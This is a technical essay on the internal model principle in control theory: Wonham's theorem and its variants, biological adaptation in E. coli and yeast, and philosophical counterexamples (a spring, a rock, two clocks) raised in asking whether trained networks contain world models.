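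The number of states in the exosystem depends partly on how it is described. If the target alternates between red and blue and the pursuer's movements don't depend on the colour, detectability fails, because red and blue targets on the same square produce identical pursuits. Wonham points out that one can then drop the requirement by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", a coarse-graining that merges outside states when they lead to the same sequence of controller states. If two states are merged, their successors are merged too, so the merged states still have a consistent update rule.

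After the merger, the controller models only the distinctions that affect it. For a target that walks along an endless line, a controller that flips between "even" and "odd" faithfully models parity and nothing else about the walk. If a controller never changes state, the entire outside world merges into one state, which the controller trivially models. This is one reason to suspect that the theorem's conclusion is too easy to satisfy.

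### Deriving autonomy from robustness

So far the proof has not used small changes in the plant at all. They enter when Wonham tries to derive the autonomy condition instead of assuming it. Let the exosystem, the plant and the controller have adjustable parameters $\mu$, $\nu$ and $\kappa$, and suppose that the system settles, regulates perfectly and remains detectable at every setting. When the exosystem's original state is $e$, let $R_\mu(e)$, $S_\nu(e)$ and $T_\kappa(e)$ be the settled states of the three parts. The controller's update rule, $\alpha_C$, then satisfies

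$$\alpha_C\big(R_\mu(e),\; S_\nu(e),\; T_\kappa(e)\big) = T_\kappa(\alpha_E(e))$$

where $\alpha_E$ is the exosystem's own update. Neither $\mu$ nor $\nu$ appears on the right. Wonham now assumes "rich parameter perturbation", which means that varying $\mu$ and $\nu$ takes the exosystem and the plant through all their possible states. The right-hand side stays the same throughout, so the controller's next state cannot depend on either of them. It can depend only on the controller's present state, and this is the autonomy condition.

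This derivation seems to cover fewer controllers than one would like. In the equation, the controller's settled state can depend on its own parameters but not on the plant's. The integrator that regulated the room doesn't meet this condition, because its settled value depends on the heater's strength. It does run on its own when the error is zero, but for a different reason, namely that the error is its only input.

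The changes to the exosystem are also mild. A perturbation moves it onto a neighbouring trajectory of the same law, as if the target had started on a different square. It doesn't change the law, so a system that is robust in this sense may still fail if the target starts to skip squares.

### A model of the environment or of everything

Baltieri and colleagues take the theorem apart to see how much of it depends on which assumption. In their definition, one system models another when a map takes the states of the second onto the states of the first and makes the square commute. The map may send many states to one, so a coarse-grained copy counts as a model and detectability isn't needed. They then list four assumptions:

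1. The environment (their word for the exosystem) runs by itself, the plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller receives input only from the plant.
2. From every starting state, the whole system eventually enters a set of states inside the target set and never leaves it.
3. Within that set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, whatever input it receives from the plant.
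4. Each environment state that occurs in that set belongs to exactly one joint state there.

The first three assumptions are enough to show that the controller models the whole attracting system, which includes the environment, the plant and the controller itself. The proof takes a few lines, because the required map is simply $\gamma$. Wonham's conclusion that the controller models the environment alone requires the fourth assumption. Under this assumption, an environment state determines the joint state, which determines the controller's state. Baltieri and colleagues call the assumption "quite strong, and hard to motivate in practice".

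A pursuer held to a looser standard shows what goes wrong without this assumption. Suppose the target set includes every state in which the pursuer is on the target's square or one square behind. The pursuer moves one square per step whenever the joint state is in the target set, and otherwise waits. If it starts one square behind, it stays one square behind forever. When the target is on square 3, the pursuer can therefore be on square 3 or square 2, and the environment's five states belong to ten settled joint states. The pursuer still satisfies the first three assumptions (with the gap between the two as the plant), but each of its squares now occurs in two joint states. Square 2, for example, occurs in $(2,2)$ and $(3,2)$. The pursuer's square therefore doesn't determine the target's exact square, even though the pursuer regulates perfectly by the standard set for it.

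In linear systems, a stable closed loop guarantees the fourth assumption, so it is less mysterious than Baltieri and colleagues make it sound. Wonham builds the same requirement into the definition of stability, comparing the exosystem to an orchestra and the plant and controller to an "attentive but passive audience". Nonlinear systems need not meet this requirement, and Bin and colleagues allow for steady states in which one exosystem state goes with several states of the plant and controller. A recurrent network that permanently stores something about how an episode began would be an example, and training often rewards that kind of memory.

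Baltieri and colleagues also stress that the model is a map between two systems, defined by someone who can describe both, and not a mechanism inside the controller. An investigator who examines the inside of a network won't find this map, but can find a set of states that follow one another in the right order. The investigator has to supply the environment to compare those states with.

### A filter that ignores its observations

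Cognitive scientists often use the term "internal model" in a different sense. On the Bayesian view, an agent has beliefs about a hidden state of the world and revises them as observations come in. When the hidden state changes over time, statisticians call this *filtering*. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model in the control-theoretic sense can be read as an unusually simple kind of filter.

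The filter is *possibilistic*, meaning a belief is a set of states that could each be the true one, without probabilities. The belief for a controller state is the set of all joint states that include that controller state. For the relaxed pursuer on square 2, the belief is $\{(2,2), (3,2)\}$.

The belief also needs a law of motion. Under the true dynamics, $(2,2)$ leads to $(3,3)$ and $(3,2)$ leads to $(4,3)$. Baltieri and colleagues replace this with a blurred law, in which each state may lead to any state that has the same controller state as its true successor. Both $(2,2)$ and $(3,2)$ may then lead to either $(3,3)$ or $(4,3)$. These two states make up the belief for square 3, where the pursuer moves next, so the pursuer's movement matches a correct update of the belief.

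The blur is also why observations make no difference. Suppose we observe that the target is on square 3 while the pursuer is on square 2. Under the true law the next state would have to be $(4,3)$, but under the blurred law both possibilities remain, so a correct filter ends up with the same belief as it would without the observation. The two beliefs must match because a controller that runs on its own cannot take in observations. The original pursuer's square picks out a single joint state, so there is nothing to blur and an observation could only confirm that state.

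Beliefs of this kind never overlap, since each joint state contains only one controller state. An ordinary filter's beliefs can overlap, as when a weather forecaster holds different beliefs on two days that both leave rain possible. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian notion of a model is more general than the control-theoretic one, which is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view. The drawback of this generality is that the same physical system usually admits many Bayesian readings. The theorem supplies one of them, and the environment in that reading need only be consistent with how the controller's states change.

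### What a trained network satisfies

Some of the assumptions are easy to meet. A network and a simulated plant running on a computer form a finite, deterministic system, as long as the joint state includes the state of any random-number generator. A road can serve as an exosystem because its bends don't depend on how a car steers, at least at a fixed speed, but other drivers can't, because they react to the car. A network with no memory meets the autonomy condition trivially. If the controller's state is whatever it carries from one step to the next, such a network has only one state, and every state of the outside world corresponds to it.

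For a network with memory, the autonomy condition is the hardest to meet. Baltieri and colleagues note that many control strategies violate it, and their example combines noise with a target set that allows a margin of error. In the ring example, suppose the target sometimes pauses for a step, unpredictably, and the pursuer still has to stay on the target's square or one behind. It can do this by moving when the target is one square ahead and waiting when they are on the same square. Under this rule, a pursuer on square 2 sometimes moves to 3 and sometimes stays, depending on where the target is. It regulates perfectly by reacting to the target even inside the target set. No pursuer that ran on its own could reliably stay within the allowed distance. Including the random-number generator in the exosystem would restore determinism, but then a controller that satisfied the autonomy condition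 would have to reproduce the noise.

Even without noise, trained networks usually keep receiving measurements while they are on target. In the analysis by Bin and colleagues, a controller that receives measurements other than the error need not generate the exogenous signal itself, because those measurements can carry the signal and the controller only has to turn them into the right output. On a bend, the inputs to the steering network of Quan and colleagues may be nonzero even when the car is in the middle of the lane, so the network could use its current measurements to respond to each bend.

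However, Wonham's form of the condition can hold even when the controller receives observations. In the earlier example of the rotating string of three digits, suppose the controller remembers the last three digits it has read. After three steps, each new digit is the same as the oldest one in memory, so the memory's present contents determine its next contents. If $K$ includes only these settled states, the autonomy condition holds, and the memory is a one-to-one copy of the string. But the memory only records its input. If someone replaces the incoming digits with zeros, it contains only zeros three steps later, whereas an oscillator like the one that regulated the room would keep oscillating.

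The third assumption of Baltieri and colleagues rules this memory out. It requires each controller state to lead to the same next state for every input that occurs on target, even inputs that never accompany that controller state in practice. The memory fails this requirement because both 0 and 1 occur as inputs and lead to different contents. This stricter form is closer to what a test for internal models needs, because it distinguishes a part that generates a signal from a part that copies one. Checking it requires feeding the network inputs that it would not have received at that moment, so recordings of normal operation are not enough.

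A small error that never vanishes can violate one of the theorem's assumptions, depending on how $K$ is defined. If $K$ contains only states with zero error, a network that always misses by a little never enters it, and the assumption of regulation fails. If $K$ includes a margin, the network receives a nonzero error inside $K$ and reacts to it, so the autonomy condition may fail. The leaky integrator is a mild case, since it held the room close to the target only because a tiny error kept replenishing the integrator's value. Without that error, an integrator with a leak of 0.01 would lose half its value in about 69 units of time.

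Better training will not always remove the error. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) shows that, for smooth controllers, the impossibility result for nonlinear plants applies even to some very simple systems. Even the ideal integrator only approaches zero error, whereas the theorem for finite sets assumes that the system reaches it in finitely many steps.

Neither Wonham's theorem nor the version by Baltieri and colleagues establishes how good a model must be when the assumptions hold only approximately, but the proof gives some indication. Its first part uses the autonomy condition once, so a fixed rule that predicts the controller's next state to within $\delta$ is enough to show that the controller approximately has its own law of motion. The second part uses the condition repeatedly, so errors can build up. Suppose the rule never increases the distance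 between two controller states. Two outside states that share a controller state can then lead to controller states that differ by at most $2n\delta$ after $n$ steps, which is 0.2 after ten steps if $\delta = 0.01$. If the controller states differ by more than that after ten steps, the two outside states must have had different controller states from the start. The controller therefore still distinguishes outside states whose effects on it soon differ by a lot, but it may not distinguish those whose effects differ only slightly or after a long time.

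For networks that never stop observing, a filter that uses its observations is probably the better description. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this kind of belief updating, though there an observer of the system supplies the model.

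## Has the principle found hidden regulators in living cells and brains?

Living cells keep many quantities on target, and biologists have used the internal model principle to work out how. The best-studied case is *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that swims towards food.

### A bacterium that gets used to its surroundings

*E. coli* swims in runs of about a second, interrupted by brief tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time and tumbles less often while an attractant is increasing. If the attractant jumps to a new level and stays there, the bacterium tumbles less at first, but within minutes its tumbling frequency returns to the old value, a return biologists call *adaptation*. The textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that adaptation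 keeps the sensors from being saturated or shut off, so the bacterium can sense gradients over five orders of magnitude of background concentration. In control theory terms, the attractant is the disturbance and the departure from the usual tumbling frequency is the error.

Receptors on the cell's surface are either active or inactive, and active ones make the cell tumble. Attractant makes a receptor less likely to be active, while chemical tags called methyl groups make it more likely. The enzyme CheR attaches the tags, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. To adapt exactly, the cell has to add just enough tags to offset the attractant. This is hard if CheB removes tags from active and inactive receptors alike, because enzyme concentrations that give exact adaptation to one change in attractant level then fail to do so for another.

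Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. CheR works at its maximum rate all the time, and CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In the simplest version, if $M$ is the amount of tagged receptor and $A$ is the amount of active receptor, then

$$\dot{M} = V_R - V_B\,\frac{A}{K + A}$$

where $V_R$ and $V_B$ are the maximum rates of the two enzymes and $K$ is the activity at which CheB reaches half its maximum. When $M$ stops changing, $A = K V_R/(V_B - V_R)$, and the attractant does not appear in this expression. With $V_R = 1$, $V_B = 3$ and $K = 2$, for example, $A$ settles at 1. If extra attractant halves the activity, CheB's rate drops from 1 to 0.6, so $M$ grows until $A$ is back at 1. Doubling $V_R$ moves the target to 4, but $A$ still returns to 4 after every change in the attractant.

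Barkai and Leibler then simulated a fuller model, with receptors that carry several tags, and compared it with 6,157 altered versions. When they randomly changed every parameter by a factor of two, over 80% of the altered systems still came within 15% of perfect adaptation, but the time the systems took to adapt varied a lot. Barkai and Leibler suggested that experimenters could check both results by changing the enzyme levels in real cells.

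In 1999, Alon and colleagues deleted the gene for CheR, put back a copy that they could turn up or down with a chemical, and filmed the cells before and after adding an attractant. As the CheR level rose from 0.4 to 6 times normal, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about 1 minute, and the tumbling frequency roughly tripled. But at every level, the cells returned to the tumbling frequency of cells that had received no attractant, within experimental error. With 12 times the normal level of CheB, the ratio of the two frequencies was 1.09 ± 0.11, where 1 would be exact adaptation.

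The experiment also tested a rival explanation. Many biologists thought that adaptation was exact because of a feedback loop in which active receptors switch CheB on. Alon and colleagues gave the cells a version of CheB without the part that receptors switch on, and the cells still adapted, with a ratio of 0.90 ± 0.13. This margin of error does not rule out small departures from exact adaptation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for them.

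In the equation for $M$, the rate of change depends only on the activity $A$ and is zero only when $A$ is on target. The tags therefore keep a running total of past error, which makes them an integrator. Yi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000) that the Barkai–Leibler model has integral control built in, and argued that any robust mechanism for perfect adaptation needs some form of it.

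Before Yi and colleagues identified the integrator, biochemists already knew about the tags, and Barkai and Leibler had worked out how the tags could produce adaptation. So the principle did not lead anyone to an unknown part of the cell. It explained why a known part worked and restricted the alternatives, since a rival account of robust adaptation would also have to include an integrator.

### A theorem without a controller

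Francis and Wonham's theorem doesn't fit a cell well because it requires a boundary between plant and controller, and regulation that survives arbitrary changes in the plant. Sontag points out that for *E. coli* these changes would include arbitrary direct connections from the attractant to the motors, which would be difficult to check by experiment.

Sontag's own theorem treats the whole system as one piece, with an input $u$ and an output $y$. It assumes that $y$ goes to zero for every input in some class, from every starting state. In place of robustness it requires *signal detection*, meaning that a sudden change in the input must show up in the output. More exactly, there must be a number $r$ such that the $r$-th derivative of $y$ is the first to depend directly on $u$, and this dependence must never vanish. Under some further technical assumptions, one can choose new variables that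 divide the system into two parts:

$$\dot{z}_1 = f_1(z_1, z_2) + u\,g_1(z_1, z_2), \qquad \dot{z}_2 = f_2(y, z_2)$$

The second part receives only $y$, and when $y = 0$ it can generate every input in the class.

The room with the integrator shows how this works for a linear system. Its response to a disturbance was $s/(s+5)^2$, and the denominator equals $s(s+10) + 25$. Rearranging gives

$$x = \frac{1}{s+10}\left(d - \frac{25}{s}\,x\right)$$

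The term $25/s$ is the integrator multiplied by its gain of 25. Someone who knew only how the room's temperature responds to disturbances could recover this term without knowing which part was the thermostat. But the calculation doesn't recover the engineer's boundary between thermostat and room, because it groups proportional control with the room.

This is useful for a trained network, where nobody has labelled the parts. If some activations hold others steady, an investigator can look for a model without first deciding which activations are the controller. But the theorem only shows that the model is somewhere in the system. If the system is a car together with its steering network, the model could be spread across both. It also need not match any single variable. In Sontag's version of the *E. coli* example, the concentrations of bound and unbound receptors both change directly with the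 attractant, and only their sum is an integrator of the output. Sontag says that in this case "there is no point in applying the theorem", because the integrator is already visible in the equations.

The signal detection condition excludes the system whose output is always zero, but it also excludes some very good controllers. Engineers usually want a disturbance to have no noticeable effect, as when a car on cruise control starts up a hill. If a steering network detected each bend in advance and compensated for it perfectly, the car would never leave the centre of the lane, so the theorem wouldn't apply to the network. For nonlinear systems, Sontag describes one of the technical assumptions as quite strong. Without it, the model may need both $y$ and its derivatives as inputs.

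The theorems for arbitrary systems left open how good a model has to be when regulation is imperfect. Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias partly answer this in *An approximate internal model principle*. They consider a family of systems with a parameter $\varepsilon$. If the output and its first $r$ derivatives eventually stay within a multiple of $\varepsilon$, and the system detects its inputs, then it contains a part that can generate each input to within a multiple of $\varepsilon$. In their example, CheB works slightly faster on bound receptors than on unbound ones, so the integrator leaks and the activity settles slightly off target.

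The result doesn't give the size of these multiples, and the proof suggests that the second can be large when the output depends only weakly on the input. The result supports the expectation that better regulation goes with a better model, but it isn't enough to calculate the minimum quality of a trained network's model from the network's measured error.

### Adaptation without an obvious integrator

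Networks can also adapt without feedback. In *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009) simulated all 16,038 ways of wiring three enzymes so that an input can reach the output, with 10,000 random sets of parameters for each. Only 395 wirings adapted reliably, and all of them contained at least one of two designs. One is a negative feedback loop, as in *E. coli*. The other is an *incoherent feedforward loop*, in which the input raises the output directly but also raises an intermediate that lowers the output.

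A simple version of the second design has an intermediate $x$ and an output $y$:

$$\dot{x} = u - x, \qquad \dot{y} = \frac{u}{x} - y$$

If the input $u$ doubles, $u/x$ doubles too and $y$ starts to rise. Then $x$ catches up with $u$, and $y$ returns to 1. Nothing in the equation for $x$ depends on $y$, so there is no feedback, and neither variable is an integrator. But let $z = \ln x - y$. Then

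$$\dot{z} = \left(\frac{u}{x} - 1\right) - \left(\frac{u}{x} - y\right) = y - 1$$

so $z$ is a perfect integrator of the error. The loop satisfies Sontag's conditions for constant positive inputs, and this combination is the model that the theorem guarantees. Once $y$ has settled at 1, the input can even be calculated from it, since $u = e^{z+1}$.

Treating this integrator like the one in *E. coli* would be misleading, because the feedforward loop protects the output from changes in the input but doesn't correct other errors. Suppose an experimenter holds the output at 1.2. In the bacterium, holding the activity above its target would make CheB keep removing tags until the experimenter stopped or the tags ran out. In the feedforward loop, $x$ would stay where it was and nothing would accumulate. The equation for $z$ holds only while $y$ follows its own law, which the experimenter has overridden.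 If the cell instead starts to break down the output 25% faster, $y$ settles at 0.8 and does not return to 1.

This difference is easy to miss through passive observation. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination*, a study of another bacterium, discusses *fold-change detection*, in which an adapted system responds to a jump in input from 1 to 2 exactly as it would to a jump from 10 to 20. The simple feedforward loop behaves this way, and so do some systems with integral feedback, so even a complete record of the response over time can fit both designs.

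An integrator made of a combination of variables can still be a real mechanism. Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built one inside *E. coli* from two proteins that bind to and disable each other. The regulated output drives the production of one of them, so the difference between their amounts accumulates the error. Forcing the output off target would make this difference grow, unlike in the feedforward loop.

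Interventions can also show where an integrator is. Yeast cells shrink in salty water and recover by making glycerol, which draws water back in. In *A systems-level analysis of perfect adaptation in yeast osmoregulation*, Muzzey, Gómez-Uribe and colleagues (2009) found that the protein Hog1 moves into the cell's nucleus after a salt shock, and that its level there then returns exactly to its earlier value. They exposed cells to sudden steps and steady ramps of salt and measured quantities such as cell volume, Hog1 and glycerol. Ramps help determine the number of integrators because they leave a constant error in a loop with one integrator, as with the heater, but no error in a loop with two. They concluded that the system has only one effective integrator, which depends on Hog1's activity as an enzyme and controls how fast the cell makes glycerol, not how fast glycerol leaks out.

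### Internal models in the brain

Neuroscientists also speak of internal models, but they often mean something else. In research on movement, a *forward model* predicts what a motor command will do to the body, and an *inverse model* computes which command will produce a desired movement. Both model the plant rather than the disturbances acting on it. The 2022 review by Bin and colleagues covers both fields, and Sepulchre and colleagues cite it to illustrate how widely the two meanings differ.

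Hunting dragonflies seem to use models of both their own bodies and their prey's motion. Mischiati and colleagues (2015), in *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering*, tracked the heads and bodies of dragonflies as they chased prey. The dragonflies turned their heads predictively to keep them pointed at the prey, without waiting for its image to move. Mischiati and colleagues inferred that the insects rely on these models, and use vision to react when the prey does something unexpected. A model of the prey's motion is close to what the principle requires, because the prey is the moving target. But this inference rests on the dragonflies' movements and doesn't locate the model in their nervous systems.

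There is also some reason to doubt that neurons contain generators that can run accurately on their own. Sepulchre and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Mainen and Sejnowski stimulated one cortical neuron 25 times with the same constant current. The first few spikes came at the same times in each trial, but later ones drifted apart. When they instead repeated one randomly fluctuating current 25 times, the spike times were highly reliable. To stay synchronized with a rhythmic disturbance, a brain might therefore need input to correct its timing, and investigators who looked only for a rhythm that continues without input could miss the brain's internal model.

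The inference worked best in *E. coli* and yeast, where biologists could measure the quantity that returned to its old value and already had a candidate mechanism, methyl tags in *E. coli* and glycerol production in yeast. They could also change the cell or its surroundings and see whether adaptation survived. Such changes are much easier in a trained network, because an investigator can set any parameter to any value. But it is harder to know which quantity the network regulates and which of its many variables might control that quantity.

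## Can something pass the test without modelling or pursuing anything?

In Wonham's theorem for arbitrary systems, an internal model is only a pattern in which the controller's states match the exosystem's states one-to-one and keep matching from step to step. Someone who finds a promising pattern of this kind inside a trained network may not know whether the network regulates anything. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this definition of an internal model is far too weak because it also covers objects that model nothing. But cognitive scientists and roboticists cite the principle as proof that intelligent behaviour requires a model of the world. One of Thobani's examples is a paper of advice for new robotics students, which cites the principle to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

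The same literature often cites an older result, the Good Regulator Theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Under their definition, a regulator models a system if the regulator's state is a function of the system's state. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A player who always putts at 63 degrees regulates perfectly, and this fixed angle counts as a model of the hole's position because a constant is a function of any variable. The fixed angle is not a model under Wonham's definition unless every position of the hole counts as the same state, so Thobani needs other examples against that definition.

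### A spring that follows the ground

Picture a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over bumpy terrain. The terrain under the front wheel is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. The terrain's state consists of its height $H$ and the change in height $\Delta H$ before the next step. Thobani gives it this law of motion:

$$H(t+1) = H(t) + \Delta H(t), \qquad \Delta H(t+1) = \begin{cases}\Delta H(t)/2 & \text{if } |\Delta H(t)| \geq 0.1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

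If the ground starts at height 0 and is about to rise by 0.8, the next heights are 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55, after which the ground stays level. The controller's state is the spring's length and the change in that length. The system is on target when the frame is not moving up or down, and Thobani stipulates that this happens exactly when the ground is level.

Higher ground presses harder on the spring, so each height corresponds to one spring length. The spring's states therefore match the terrain's one-to-one, and because the terrain follows a fixed rule, the spring's states do too. By Wonham's definition, the spring models the terrain. But its length follows the terrain only because the ground presses on it at every step, so a spring taken off the bicycle couldn't be used to predict the road ahead.

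Thobani says the bicycle also satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but this depends on a loose reading of one of them. Wonham requires the settled state for each exosystem state to lie in the target set. Here the exosystem's states include slopes, and on a slope the frame is off target. The assumption holds only if the exosystem contains only level ground, and then the spring matches a set of constant heights and no bumps. The spring also contributes nothing to success as Thobani defines it, because the ground levels out by itself and a bicycle with a rigid fork would reach the target at the same moment.

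### A rock that keeps time with the waves

Thobani's second argument still works after the obvious repair, which is to require that the outside world has no influence on the controller while the system is on target. It applies to anything that contains a clock and a mark. The clock is a part that reliably passes through a sequence of states without repeating one. The mark records the exosystem's initial state and never changes afterwards.

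The mark gives the starting point and the clock gives the time since then, so together they determine the exosystem's present state. An observer can therefore group the controller's states by the exosystem state they occur with. The groups match the exosystem's states one-to-one because the observer defined them that way.

Thobani's example is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The rock's radioactive decay acts as the clock, and the first wave sets the mark. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, a low one drags it to the seabed, and no later wave moves it.

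| Time | Rock's state after a high first wave | Wave | Group | Rock's state after a low first wave | Wave | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, beach) | High | A | (0, seabed) | Low | B |
| 1 | (1, beach) | Low | B | (1, seabed) | High | A |
| 2 | (2, beach) | High | A | (2, seabed) | Low | B |
| 3 | (3, beach) | Low | B | (3, seabed) | High | A |

Wherever the rock ended up, it alternates between group A when the wave is high and group B when the wave is low. The rock therefore models the waves under the repaired definition.

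The match comes entirely from how the observer groups the states. Suppose the waves on another beach are either always high or always low. A rock there would pass through exactly the same states as in the table, but the observer would now put all the beach states in one group and all the seabed states in the other, so the rock would count as a model of constant waves.

Thobani adapted this construction from the philosophy of mind. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, carries out every computation that a machine with finitely many states can perform. He divided seven minutes of such a system's existence into seven stages and called the odd stages A and the even stages B. He could then say that the system had run a machine that alternates between A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that this reproduces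 only a single run. To implement a machine, a system must also behave correctly under slightly different conditions and from starting states that never occurred. But Chalmers also found that a system with a clock and a dial (a part that stays wherever it is set) meets this objection for machines that take no input. Thobani's mark is a dial that the exosystem sets, so asking what the rock would have done from a different starting state doesn't rule out the construction.

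Thobani thinks that, in general, a person couldn't use the rock to predict the waves. Each group is an infinite list of states, and unless its members have something else in common, nobody can tell which group the rock is in without looking at the sea. That is a good answer for arbitrary groupings but a weaker one for this rock, because a short rule picks out group A: the time is even and the rock is on the beach, or the time is odd and the rock is on the seabed. But anyone applying the rule has to work out whether the time is even or odd, which is all there is to the waves' dynamics, so the rule already contains the alternation.

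*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a similar point about computation. In Putnam's sense, a list of consecutive integers can implement any program if integer N stands for step N, but the mapping then only lists the program's steps. The essay argues that not every mapping has to do the computation itself, and draws on the idea of a reduction in complexity theory, which translates one problem into another. Theorists limit how much computation a reduction may use, so that the translation can't simply solve the problem. An investigator could likewise require the rule for reading a model out of a network to be much simpler than the dynamics it is supposed to reveal.

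### Two clocks that agree

Some false positives arise without clever grouping. Suppose a clock in Aberystwyth and a clock in Brighton both show the right time. Their hands match at every moment and each runs on its own, so by Wonham's definition each clock models the other. But moving the Brighton clock's hands forward three hours has no effect on the Aberystwyth clock.

If we count only hours, the two clocks have 144 joint states, and their joint update rule splits into a separate rule for each clock. Baltieri and colleagues call a model *trivial* when the system divides in this way, because the state of one part then gives no information about the rest. However, in the 12 joint states where the clocks agree, the hour in Aberystwyth does reveal the hour in Brighton, because someone set the clocks to the same time.

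Wonham's stability assumption excludes the pair of clocks. It requires the system to reach its settled states from every joint state, but clocks that start three hours apart stay three hours apart. The rock fails for the same reason. If someone carries it from the beach to the seabed, its groups are out of step with the waves from then on. Thobani's summary of the assumption omits this attraction and requires only that the exosystem's state determines the other states. Two explanations of the theorem for AI safety researchers, *The Internal Model Principle* and *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II*, likewise assume only that the system stays among the good states once it is there. The rock and the clocks are therefore good counterexamples to Wonham's definition of a model and to these weaker versions of the theorem, but they don't satisfy the assumptions in Wonham's note.

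Even with the stability assumption, the theorem leaves out much of what people mean by an agent. The assumption implies that the outside world influences the controller, unless the exosystem always comes to rest in the same state, because a controller that is out of sync with the exosystem must get back in sync. But the theorem doesn't require the controller to act on anything, and the weaker versions don't require influence in either direction, as with the clocks. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II* objects that the controller can't influence its environment. This is slightly unfair, because Wonham's setup includes a plant that the controller may affect, but the proof would still work if the controller had no effect on it.

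The theorem also describes the controller only while the system is on target, whereas an agent spends much of its time off target. The pursuer on the ring of squares reached its target by standing still, and while it waited, its own square did not indicate where the target was. The theorem therefore does not cover optimisation, in the sense of moving from worse states to better ones. It divides states only into good ones and all others, with no degrees of success.

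Agents usually keep observing the world, which conflicts with the autonomy condition, and they cope with chance events, which a controller running on its own cannot do. If a single wave failed to arrive, the rock would be out of step for good. The rock and the clocks also suggest that the conditions of the weaker versions are too easy to meet. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II* reports that it is hard to find non-trivial systems that meet both the autonomy condition and detectability, which sounds like the opposite problem. Both can be true if most of the systems that come to mind are some kind of clock. Linear regulators such as the room's oscillator are an important exception, although they never quite reach the target they approach.

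### Restating the theorem as a definition

A shorter version of the theorem makes it easier to see why clocks satisfy it. Let $\gamma$ again be the map from joint states to controller states. On the settled states, the autonomy condition and detectability together imply that $\gamma$ is one-to-one, and any map that is one-to-one there has both properties. We can therefore replace the two assumptions with the single assumption that $\gamma$ is one-to-one on the settled states. The controller's own update rule is then

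$$\bar{\alpha} = \gamma \circ \alpha \circ \gamma^{-1}$$

Here $\gamma^{-1}$ maps each controller state to the only settled joint state it can belong to. Any renaming of states passes the test. For example, if a lamp alternates between on and off, and a sign reads "left" when the lamp is on and "right" when it is off, the sign models the lamp under this test.

This looks more like a definition of an internal model than a discovery about controllers. In the comments on *The Internal Model Principle*, a reader objects that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The reply largely agrees, but adds that Wonham's interesting claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions when they regulate successfully. This defence works well for the linear theorem, where a controller that receives only the error is autonomous when the error is zero, and an engineer can check both conditions. For a network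 that nobody designed, an investigator still has to establish that the assumptions hold.

A reformulation from 2026 tries to make the controller matter more. It adds a map $\pi$ that gives the controller's plan in each joint state $x$, and requires the plan to become the controller's next state:

$$\gamma(\alpha(x)) = \pi(x)$$

Someone who knows $\gamma$ and $\pi$ but not $\alpha$ can then narrow down what happens next, since $x$ can only lead to a joint state whose controller state is $\pi(x)$. The reformulation defines the internal model as this set of possibilities:

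$$M(x) = \{\,y : \gamma(y) = \pi(x)\,\}$$

If every set $M(x)$ contains a single state, the controller reveals the dynamics of the whole system. If the controller's state never changes, $M(x)$ contains every state and the controller reveals nothing.

Suppose two clocks show only 0 or 1 and change at every step, and treat the first as the controller. From $(0,0)$, the first clock's plan is 1, so the next joint state is either $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$. An observer can conclude that it is $(1,1)$ only by also knowing that the clocks always agree. The new definition separates what the controller reveals from what the observer already knew, whereas Wonham's definition combines them. The new definition also applies to every joint state, including bad ones.

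But the new condition is still easy to meet. We can define $\pi(x)$ as $\gamma(\alpha(x))$ for any part of any system, and the rock's "plan" is then to be an hour older. The definition also doesn't measure success. Suppose a controller moves a counter along a number line by $-1$, 0 or 1 at each step, and its state is its next move. One version always moves the counter towards zero and another always moves it away. In both cases, the plan determines the next move but not the counter's next position, so the definition doesn't favour the controller that gets the counter to zero. The dynamics are also still deterministic, and nobody has yet proved that a more effective controller must have a more informative $M$.

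### What would exclude the spring, the rock and the clocks?

Fixing the permitted groupings in advance would rule out most versions of the rock. Chalmers considers a similar objection to Putnam, that the grouped states are unnatural, and doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could exclude such groupings. An investigator can manage without that line by deciding beforehand which readings of a network's activity will count, such as weighted sums of its activations, and testing the chosen reading on new data. A list of the rock's states from the first hundred hours would not determine which group the next state belongs to. The rock would still pass if the permitted readings included the rule about even and odd times, and the spring and the clocks would pass anyway, since a length or the position of a clock's hands needs no grouping.

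Philosophers of cognitive science call the ability to run without input *decouplability*. Requiring it excludes the spring, because a spring that has settled on level ground changes length as soon as someone moves the wheel to higher ground, even if that ground is also level. The rock and the clocks pass easily, because they always run without input. Thobani mentions decouplability as a possible further requirement but considers the full version rather strong. A controller of the kind Wonham describes never fully meets this requirement, because the controller receives an error signal whenever the system leaves the target set.

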